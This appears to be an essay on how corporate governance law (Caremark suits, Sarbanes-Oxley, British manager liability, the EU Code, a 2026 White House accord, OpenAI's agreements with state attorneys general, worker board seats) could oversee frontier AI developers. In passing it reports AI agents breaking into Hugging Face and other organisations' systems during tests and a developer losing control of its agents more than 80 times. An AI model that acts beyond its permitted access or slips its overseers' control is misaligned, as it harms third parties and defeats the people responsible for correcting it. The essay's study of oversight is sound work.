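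But Delaware judges apply the duty mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks. They dismissed a suit against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars of losses on subprime mortgages. Until 2026 few laws dealt specifically with dangerous AI models, so a board that ignored the dangers of its company's models might have been ignoring only a business risk. State laws now require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a board that never asks whether the company is doing so is neglecting a legal risk. The risk of being sued for that neglect may worry directors more than a fine of $1 million.

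### Why most claims fail

*Marchand* briefly made these suits look much easier to win. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 later rulings on whether a claim could proceed. Four of the first nine claims survived, but only one of the next 12. Surviving this stage only means that the case continues, although defendants often then settle.

In 2019, the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim against the directors of Clovis Oncology, which was testing a cancer drug under strict trial protocols. It was one of the early claims of this kind to survive a motion to dismiss. The shareholders alleged that the board had ignored signs that managers were inflating the drug's results by breaking the protocol. A board that knew its company was misreporting a model's safety tests would be in a similar position.

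Claims about poor security have been less successful. When shareholders sued over a data breach at Marriott, the Delaware courts accepted that cybersecurity had become a central compliance risk that boards should monitor. They still dismissed the case because the directors had neither abandoned oversight nor deliberately left known problems unfixed.

In 2021, a judge allowed shareholders to pursue a claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The case settled for $237 million, which Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* calls the largest settlement of its kind in Delaware. The board had a safety committee by January 2024, when a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, and a judge dismissed the claims in August 2026.

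An OpenAI shareholder would probably meet the same obstacle. The *New York Times* reported that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Those concerns seem to have stopped with management, as the warnings at Blue Bell did. But OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that has asked for delays, so a plaintiff would struggle to argue that there was no oversight at all. The plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew of the danger and chose to do nothing.

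### Sarbanes-Oxley: signatures and controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this vague duty with specific tasks, though only for financial reporting. The independent directors on a listed company's audit committee may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee, not management, hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must also give employees a confidential way to report doubts about the accounts.

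The chief executive and chief financial officer sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it isn't misleading, and that they have told the auditor and audit committee about any serious weakness in the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was willful. Management must report each year on whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them.

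The control reports turned out to be the expensive part. In a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, companies that needed the auditor's opinion put their yearly cost at about $2.3 million on average, down from $2.9 million before regulators simplified the rules in 2007. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly traded shares, the threshold at which the reports became compulsory. Those above it reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance reduced their market value.

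Exempting small companies had costs too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some of these companies neither disclosed nor fixed weak controls, which the study estimates lowered their earnings by $719 million. That figure depends on a statistical guess about which companies were hiding weaknesses, so the finding that losses exceeded savings matters more than the exact difference.

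The criminal penalties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have had less effect than their severity suggests. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, argued that subordinates had hidden a $2.7 billion fraud from him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. The certificate that executives sign covers only what they know, so they have some incentive not to ask questions.

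For AI, the most useful part to copy may be the rule about who hires the auditor. Under Illinois's audit law, the developer hires the auditor, and the executives who want to launch a model are allowed to make that choice. Congress would have to apply an AI version based on computing power or revenue rather than stock market listing, because OpenAI isn't listed and has postponed its plans to list.

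### The British regime: one name for each job

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions or to their own ignorance. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, takes away both excuses. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that every area of the business has someone in charge.

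If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator looks up which manager was responsible for that area. It can fine or ban the manager if it proves they did not take the steps a reasonable person in the job would have taken. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but the government reversed this before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

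For example, in April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, which broke down and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's main supplier was ready. The case is about the closest banking equivalent to releasing an AI model too early. The regulator did not have to prove that Abarca had lied or acted in bad faith.

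When the same regulator evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have good reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work and the evaluation had no comparison group. Fines on individuals, like Abarca's, have been rare. Firms complain about slow approvals and paperwork, and in July 2025 the government set out to halve the regime's burden.

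### The European Code of Practice

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. The Code borrows this approach from banking but doesn't make any individual liable. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risk their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and may not also run research or products. An internal auditor or a similar person checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the oversight body.

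Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns. Separating the monitor from the product side is the most valuable of these terms, because someone who has to meet a launch date is badly placed to judge whether a test result matters. But the company picks all four, no regulator approves them, and any fine under the AI Act falls on the company.

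### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document with the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the wording, each company commits to four layers of control:

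1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
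4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is close to the European division of jobs and to what a careful lawyer would recommend after *Marchand*. The companies were already doing some of it or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The fourth layer requires more of Google and Meta, which had no such committee, although Zuckerberg would still have the votes to decide who sits on Meta's.

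The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the SI Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The wording on the boards is looser. The White House announced that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit.

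The accord also contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. When the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord gives it no means of acting on that warning. Other laws might help a little. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a listed company that falsely told investors it had complied could face a securities suit.

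Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. This criticism is fair and applies to each layer. The company writes the standards, chooses the auditor and decides which directors count as independent, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's findings. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law. If Congress did so, the committees and auditors would at least already be in place.

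### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer incorporated in Delaware plans to release a model in two weeks. A test shows that the model can carry out cyberattacks beyond the limit in the company's safety framework, and that the safeguards don't reliably stop it. The engineers want six more weeks, but the sales team has promised the model to customers. The table shows how each set of duties would apply to this case. Sarbanes-Oxley and the British regime don't cover AI safety, so their rows show how an AI safety statute modeled on each would apply.

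| | Who must hear of the result | Who signs | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caremark* | The board, through whatever reporting system it has set up | Nobody | Directors or officers who acted in bad faith |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, adapted | The board committee and the outside auditor | The chief executive and the head of safety | Anyone who knowingly signs a false report |
| Senior Managers Regime, adapted | The regulator, from the manager responsible for model safety | Nobody at launch, because the manager accepted the responsibility on taking the job | The company, and the manager if he or she failed to take reasonable steps |
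| EU Code | The executives in charge of the risk and the oversight committee, then the AI Office through the company's report on the model | No named person | The company |
| White House accord | The board committee | Nobody | Nobody |

Under *Caremark*, the directors could discuss the result for an hour, record their reasons, launch on time and probably be safe in court. They would face liability if they knew the launch broke the company's published framework, because that would breach state law, and knowingly approving a breach is bad faith even when it is profitable. The company could avoid the breach by loosening the framework before the launch.

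A chief executive who signed an honest report of the failed test could also launch the model, since the signature certifies only the report. The executive would still find it hard to claim later that nobody had mentioned the problem. The accord's board committee must make sure that the company fixes the fault, but the fix can come after the model's release to customers.

The British approach puts the most pressure on the launch decision. The manager for model safety would have to tell the regulator promptly about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to hear, and would know that a fine or a ban might follow if the model did damage. If the chief executive overruled the manager, the regulator could also ask whether that was reasonable. This would work only if the company were bound by a rule and the regulator had staff who could understand the test.

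### Getting bad news to the board

Directors can carry out these duties only if somebody tells them the result. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examines how this worked at OpenAI. The Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal. The board therefore relied on people chosen by the chief executive it was meant to check.

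Caputo's remedy is modelled on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments to the safety teams, team members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work whether or not the company grew. Caputo admits that this would slow decisions and use up resources, and still thinks that outside regulation is necessary.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes a unit that reports directly to the board and assesses whether the company's risk management works. Staff could also take concerns to it. Without repeating every dangerous-capability test, the unit could check whether the tests took place, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether the summary that reached the board matched what the testers wrote. Blue Bell's directors heard about a good audit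 but not about the positive listeria tests, and an internal auditor who reported to them might have noticed the omission.

### Paperwork and cautious directors

Critics expect such duties to produce paperwork and nervous directors rather than better decisions, and experience with *Caremark* gives this view a good deal of support. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) analyzed every Delaware case since the doctrine began and found that it has changed what boards do, although courts rarely impose liability. After the second Boeing suit, the law firm Cooley advised that records of a sound process are a powerful defense. A company that follows this advice will keep better records but won't necessarily build safer aircraft, and Boeing's safety committee did not prevent the 2024 blowout.

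*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting tricks to improve their results and more on changes to the business, such as cutting research spending. An AI company that had to report failed tests might likewise run fewer of them, or word the questions so that a model was unlikely to fail. A duty to report results therefore needs a minimum list of tests that someone outside the company sets.

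There is also fairly strong evidence that such duties make companies more cautious. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones and found that the American companies took fewer risks after the Act, investing less and holding more cash. For an ordinary company, this may be a pure loss. But a frontier developer's directors are probably not cautious enough to begin with, because its shareholders collect most of the profit from an early release while outsiders bear much of the damage from a bad one. The greater danger is that directors will be cautious about their own liability and avoid asking for test results, because the minutes would show that they had seen them.

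Accountants also broadly agree on what correct accounts look like, so an auditor can check an executive's certification of financial controls. There is no equivalent standard for a safe model. A certificate that a company's safety controls are "effective" would therefore mean little today, and an honest executive might refuse to sign it.

Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring executives to report facts instead. The law could require the head of safety to send the board committee a short report of any failed test within two days. It could also require the chief executive to sign a short statement before launch that lists the unresolved failures and the reasons for going ahead. If the model later caused harm, a court or regulator would know who had been told about the failures and who had decided to release it anyway.

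## Conditions negotiated with a single company

An official who could sue a company, or block a deal it wants, can offer not to if the company changes its internal governance. The company will usually agree if the lawsuit or the blocked deal would hurt it more than the changes. This lets one official obtain terms that no legislature has passed, including some that the official's state could not impose by law. For example, a Delaware corporation can promise California a certain kind of board, even though California can't decide by statute who sits on it.

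The official has the most bargaining power just before signing the agreement. Whether the terms still matter five years later depends on what the official can do to a company that breaks them.

### Why two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built its business under that nonprofit. A nonprofit has to use its assets for its stated purpose, but it has no shareholders who could sue if its directors gave the assets away. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue.

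Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits everyone. Its beneficiaries are therefore "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI bases the state's authority on a charity statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with business or assets in California.

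In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have become a grant-making charity with a minority stake. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, but by then it had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In late October 2025, both attorneys general promised not to object to the revised plan, in return for a list of conditions.

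### What OpenAI agreed to

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions by OpenAI. California and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones, but only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group, through a special class of shares. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, issue new shares that carry the right to vote on directors. The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation has its powers only while it holds the special shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares.

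On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the balancing that the law expects of an ordinary public benefit corporation. But neither the Group's mission nor the Foundation's explicitly mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a nonprofit scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), expects this to make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

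The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, which should include training and internal tests, but the agreement doesn't explicitly let it halt those. According to the agreement, a separate contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security decisions. OpenAI must give that contract to Bonta's office but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

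The boards may overlap almost completely. Only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had to stay off the Group's board from the start, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who would do the same. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two banks that are OpenAI customers.

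The restructuring also gave the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed. Besides its stake in the Group, it received a right to additional shares if the Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable because the committee's members also have to look after the Foundation's wealth.

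The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, weaker rights for the Foundation's special shares or a move out of the state. Attorney General Bonta can't veto these changes, but if he objects, he has those three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The agreement has no end date, but a later attorney general and OpenAI could end it by written agreement.

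### Who can enforce the terms, and what has happened since

| Condition | Who can enforce it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them | The Foundation, or the attorneys general if its directors neglect their duties | Two new directors in July 2026, no known removals |
| The Group's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The attorneys general and, in principle, shareholders | None |
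| The committee can halt a release | The committee, the Foundation under its contract with the Group, and the attorneys general | Two formal requests for a delay, at unknown dates |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | The attorneys general | Paul Christiano, appointed September 9, 2026 |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | The attorneys general | None by September 2026 |
| A yearly public report on progress toward the mission | The attorneys general | None by September 2026 |

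Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the agreement, so members of the public who believe that the committee let a dangerous model through cannot sue under it. The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the Group, whose boards overlap, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a lawsuit over a breach. Shareholders could cite the safety clause in the Group's charter, but they stand to profit from an early release.

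When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The two delays that Kolter described in court are some evidence against this. But the committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreement. In that case, the attorneys general preserved a check that already worked.

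The condition on board membership clearly produced a result. OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal on its first anniversary, dismissed this as the bare minimum. A company is likely to meet a term that specifies a date and a number, because a failure would be embarrassing and easy to detect.

Bonta sued the Foundation and the Group on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business in the state, whether or not a charity controls it.

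According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Under the 2025 agreement, its senior managers already had to meet with his office every quarter and provide "timely information" about operations. If the complaint is accurate, this promise was too vague to help much when the state needed details.

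Bonta may have a stronger tool, because he promised not to object only if OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. In May 2026 a coalition of civic groups asked him to revisit the deal, arguing that evidence from Musk's lawsuit suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the groups also want an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Two coalition members, Aguilar and Bracy, assert in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation had received a fair price. Moelis did analyze the deal for Delaware, but Jennings's announcement doesn't give the firm's conclusion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so even if Bonta could prove that it misled him, a judge would hesitate to undo a structure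 that so many investors have relied on.

### Facebook's privacy order

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had violated a 2012 order on users' privacy. The new order runs for 20 years and intervenes more in the company's management than OpenAI's agreement does.

An FTC order required Facebook's board to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses them, and only a supermajority vote can remove them, which was meant to protect them from Mark Zuckerberg. The privacy committee approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only it can dismiss them. Zuckerberg and these officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program meets the order's requirements, and a false certificate exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. An outside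 assessor approved by the FTC reviews the program every two years and reports to the privacy committee each quarter.

The earlier order also required an outside assessor. In 2017 that assessor, PwC, found Facebook's privacy controls effective, even though its review covered the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users. The FTC learned from this, and its 2019 order bars the assessor from relying mainly on what managers say.

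Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's business model intact and shielded its executives from liability for what had already happened. Meta later reported spending more than $8 billion on its privacy program. But in May 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied and pointed to gaps that the assessor had found. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the program met the order's requirements. Meta challenged the FTC's power to rewrite the order, and the dispute moved to the courts, so the FTC could not quickly impose consequences for the gaps.

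Meta shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware for letting the company break the 2012 order, and the defendants settled during the trial in 2025 for $190 million. A regulator's order creates the kind of legal obligation that a *Caremark* claim needs, so shareholders can help enforce terms they did not negotiate.

### Foreign-owned defense contractors

The US government has much longer experience of reshaping the boards of foreign-owned companies that do classified work. Such a company can't hold the necessary security clearance until it accepts limits on its parent's influence.

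Under a special security agreement, the foreign parent keeps some seats on the American company's board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The outside directors must be US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to either company, and the government must approve each one. They and cleared managers form a committee that controls access to classified and export-controlled information. The parent's representatives may not see this information without authorization. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, has such an agreement.

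A proxy agreement is stricter. At least three approved Americans vote the parent's shares and run the company almost independently of the parent. The parent still collects the profits but has a say only in a few major matters, such as a sale, a merger or bankruptcy.

These arrangements have a big advantage over the OpenAI and Facebook agreements because the company needs its clearance every day, and the government can withdraw it without first winning a lawsuit. Pressure through other government contracts works in a similar way. Officials also review compliance with the agreement every year.

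Secrecy makes the results hard to judge, and the evidence is mixed. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department could not be sure its oversight of these contractors was sufficient. One foreign-owned company appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any protection was in place. T-Mobile, which Deutsche Telekom controls, accepted a similar agreement when it merged with Sprint. In 2024 the committee that reviews foreign investment announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failing to report some of it promptly.

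A security agreement would work better for protecting a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, than for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Approved directors could guard the weights because it is fairly easy to specify who may open a file and to check who did. Having a clearance and the required citizenship doesn't give a director the judgment needed to decide on a release.

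### Monitors

A judge can also appoint a monitor, an outsider who reads a company's documents, interviews its staff and reports on whether it is keeping to a court order. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, she appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor the company's antitrust compliance. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview its top executives, and tried to have him removed. The Justice Department let the monitorship end after two years. It told the court that Apple had never really cooperated with Bromwich, but that its compliance program had improved a good deal.

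The California suit could lead to something similar. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI stop its risky activities. A judge who granted one might want a monitor inside the company to check that it complied. The monitor would have no vote on the board but could read the test logs, which may be more useful than a vote if bad news never reaches the directors.

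### A bargain with one company

Bonta's investigation and negotiations took about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That is quick for a government, though slow for an AI company. Without a vote in any legislature, he and Jennings obtained a committee with the power to halt releases, which none of the three state AI laws requires. They could also fit the terms to OpenAI's unusual structure. Ellen Aprill, the scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have.

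They could do this only because OpenAI's founders had set up a charity ten years earlier. Officials have no such leverage over Google, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic has a trust, but its legal advisers say that the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable. To bargain with these companies, an official would have to wait for a violation or for a deal that needs approval, like the takeover of U.S. Steel that gave the U.S. government a golden share.

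The conditions therefore bind only OpenAI. OpenAI complained that Bonta's lawsuit also "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. If Kolter's committee holds a model back for six weeks, customers can buy from a company that has no such committee, which gives the committee's members a reason not to use their power.

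Private negotiation also lets officials pursue aims other than safety. Bonta presented OpenAI's promise to stay in California as one of the deal's achievements, alongside safety, although the promise does not benefit people elsewhere. Private terms also make it harder for outsiders to notice when enforcement weakens. After the bank HSBC settled a money-laundering case in 2012, a monitor reported on its progress for years, but a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to read the monitor's report.

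An agreement is less likely to lapse if breaking it has automatic consequences for the company. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size until it had improved its governance. The cap stayed in place until June 2025, and the Federal Reserve never had to go back to court to maintain the pressure. An agreement with an AI developer could similarly limit the computing power for its next training run until an outside evaluator confirmed that it had kept its earlier promises. Bonta and Jennings could have asked for such a limit in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent, but now they would probably have to persuade a judge to impose it.

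## Board seats for workers and other affected groups

A legislature can go further than an attorney general and require every large company to have directors whom the shareholders don't choose. Germany has done this since the early 1950s through codetermination, which lets employees elect some of the directors. Germany's experience shows how such seats work and how much power they carry, although its legislators weren't thinking about dangerous products.

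### How German companies share their boards

Large German companies have two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board hires, pays, monitors and dismisses the executives and approves the biggest decisions, such as large investments. Nobody may sit on both, and workers get seats only on the supervisory board.

In Germany, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. Above 2,000 employees they elect half, under a 1976 law that the Constitutional Court upheld in 1979. Shareholders can still outvote workers because the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, also describes a stricter 1951 law for coal, iron and steel companies, which gives the two sides equal numbers and shareholders no casting vote.

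Employees vote by secret ballot, usually directly but through delegates in companies with more than 8,000 workers. Only staff in Germany can vote. If workers hold six of 12 seats, four go to the company's own employees, one of whom must be a senior manager, and two to candidates nominated by trade unions. Shareholders can't remove a director elected by the workforce, but the workforce can by a three-quarters majority. Worker directors see the same papers as other directors and have the same duty to keep them confidential.

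### Counting votes on a board of 12

Suppose all the worker directors of a German AI company vote to postpone a model's release by six weeks. The outcome depends on how many shareholder directors vote with them.

| Shareholder directors who join | With four worker directors | With six worker directors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails, 4 to 8 | Ties, then fails on the chair's extra vote |
| One | Fails, 5 to 7 | Passes, 7 to 5 |
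| Two | Fails on a tie, 6 to 6 | Passes, 8 to 4 |
| Three | Passes, 7 to 5 | Passes, 9 to 3 |

Worker directors can block a decision slightly more easily than they can win a vote. If the executives need the board's consent to release the model, four worker directors on a twelve-member board can stop them with the help of two shareholder directors, because a tie means no consent. Six worker directors need only one shareholder director to join them or abstain, since an abstention lets them win by six votes to five. If all six shareholder directors vote against them, the chair's extra vote breaks the tie and they lose. The senior manager among the worker directors may also side with the executives, because that director's career depends on them.

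Six worker directors who vote together can still delay the appointment or dismissal of an executive, which first requires two-thirds of the board, or eight of the 12 votes. If the motion falls short, a mediation committee has a month to suggest a solution. After that, a simple majority is enough, and the chair can again break a tie. A month's delay can matter in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back in less than a week.

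These votes affect a model release only if the board gets to decide on it. A German supervisory board can't manage the company, but it can list the kinds of decision that need its consent, and a majority of its members could add model releases to the list. If the board then refused a release, the executives could appeal to the shareholders, who can overrule the board with three-quarters of the votes cast.

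Directors who can't win a vote can still make sure the board knows about a problem. Any member of a German supervisory board can demand that the executives report to the board on a subject, and can call a meeting if the chair refuses. At Blue Bell, and apparently at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, warnings reached management but not the board. A worker director who had heard the warnings from colleagues could have put the matter on the board's agenda without another director's support.

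### What the studies measured

The best evidence on worker directors comes from a political compromise in Germany. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Parliament then exempted companies with up to 500 employees that were incorporated on or after August 10, 1994, while older ones had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies incorporated in the two years on either side of that date, which differed little except in whether this rule applied to them.

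Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3% higher pay, and the study could rule out a gain of more than 4%. Companies with worker directors owned somewhat more buildings and machinery and produced 2% to 8% more per worker. Critics had predicted that these companies would invest less because workers would use their seats to take the profits, but the study found no such drop.

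Gorton and Schmid's *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004) reached a much less favorable result. It found that companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third, and had longer payrolls and more debt. An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), put the discount at 26%. It compared each company's market value with the value of its assets in the accounts, using annual data from 1989 to 1993 drawn from the 250 largest listed companies outside finance.

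These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 1994 reform affected mostly small companies, few of them listed, and its study compared giving workers a third of the seats with giving them none. Gorton and Schmid studied large listed companies and compared half the seats with a third. On a board of 12, going from a third to half reduces the allies workers need for a majority from three to one, so it could well have a bigger effect. The two studies also measured different things. A company that keeps more staff than its shareholders would like may be worth less to them without being any less productive.

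The 1994 study deserves more trust, though, because a company's date of incorporation is close to random. Workers get half the seats only in companies with more than 2,000 employees, so the effect of the seats is hard to separate from the effect of size. Gorton and Schmid controlled for size, but this works only if their model is right. Other results in this field have proved fragile. FitzRoy and Kraft estimated in 1993 that the 1976 law had cut productivity by almost a fifth, but in 2005, with better data, they found a small gain.

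Later studies also mostly find modest effects. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report small positive effects on wages in Finland, which introduced worker directors in 1991. They report similar results from France, where relations between unions and employers are much more hostile. They also examined ten reforms across 14 European countries and found no significant change in wages, productivity or economic growth, although country-level estimates are imprecise. One of their explanations is that shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. Addison and Schnabel (2009), in *Worker Directors*, concluded from earlier research that companies probably perform best when workers hold less than half of the seats.

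None of these studies measured whether worker directors make a company's products safer for other people. The closest evidence is a 1987 study of 64 companies by Benelli, Loderer and Lys, which found that share prices fluctuated less after the 1976 law, perhaps because the companies chose less risky investments. But workers have a reason to avoid financial risk because it threatens their own jobs. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, cite evidence that workers with half the seats accept slightly lower pay in return for protection from layoffs, which doesn't protect people outside the company from being injured by its products.

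Volkswagen is a discouraging example. Workers held half of the 20 seats on its supervisory board in 2015, when American regulators revealed that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The worker directors may not have known, but the cheating went on for years at a company where labor was unusually powerful, and many of the people who could have exposed it were employees.

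### Bills for American companies

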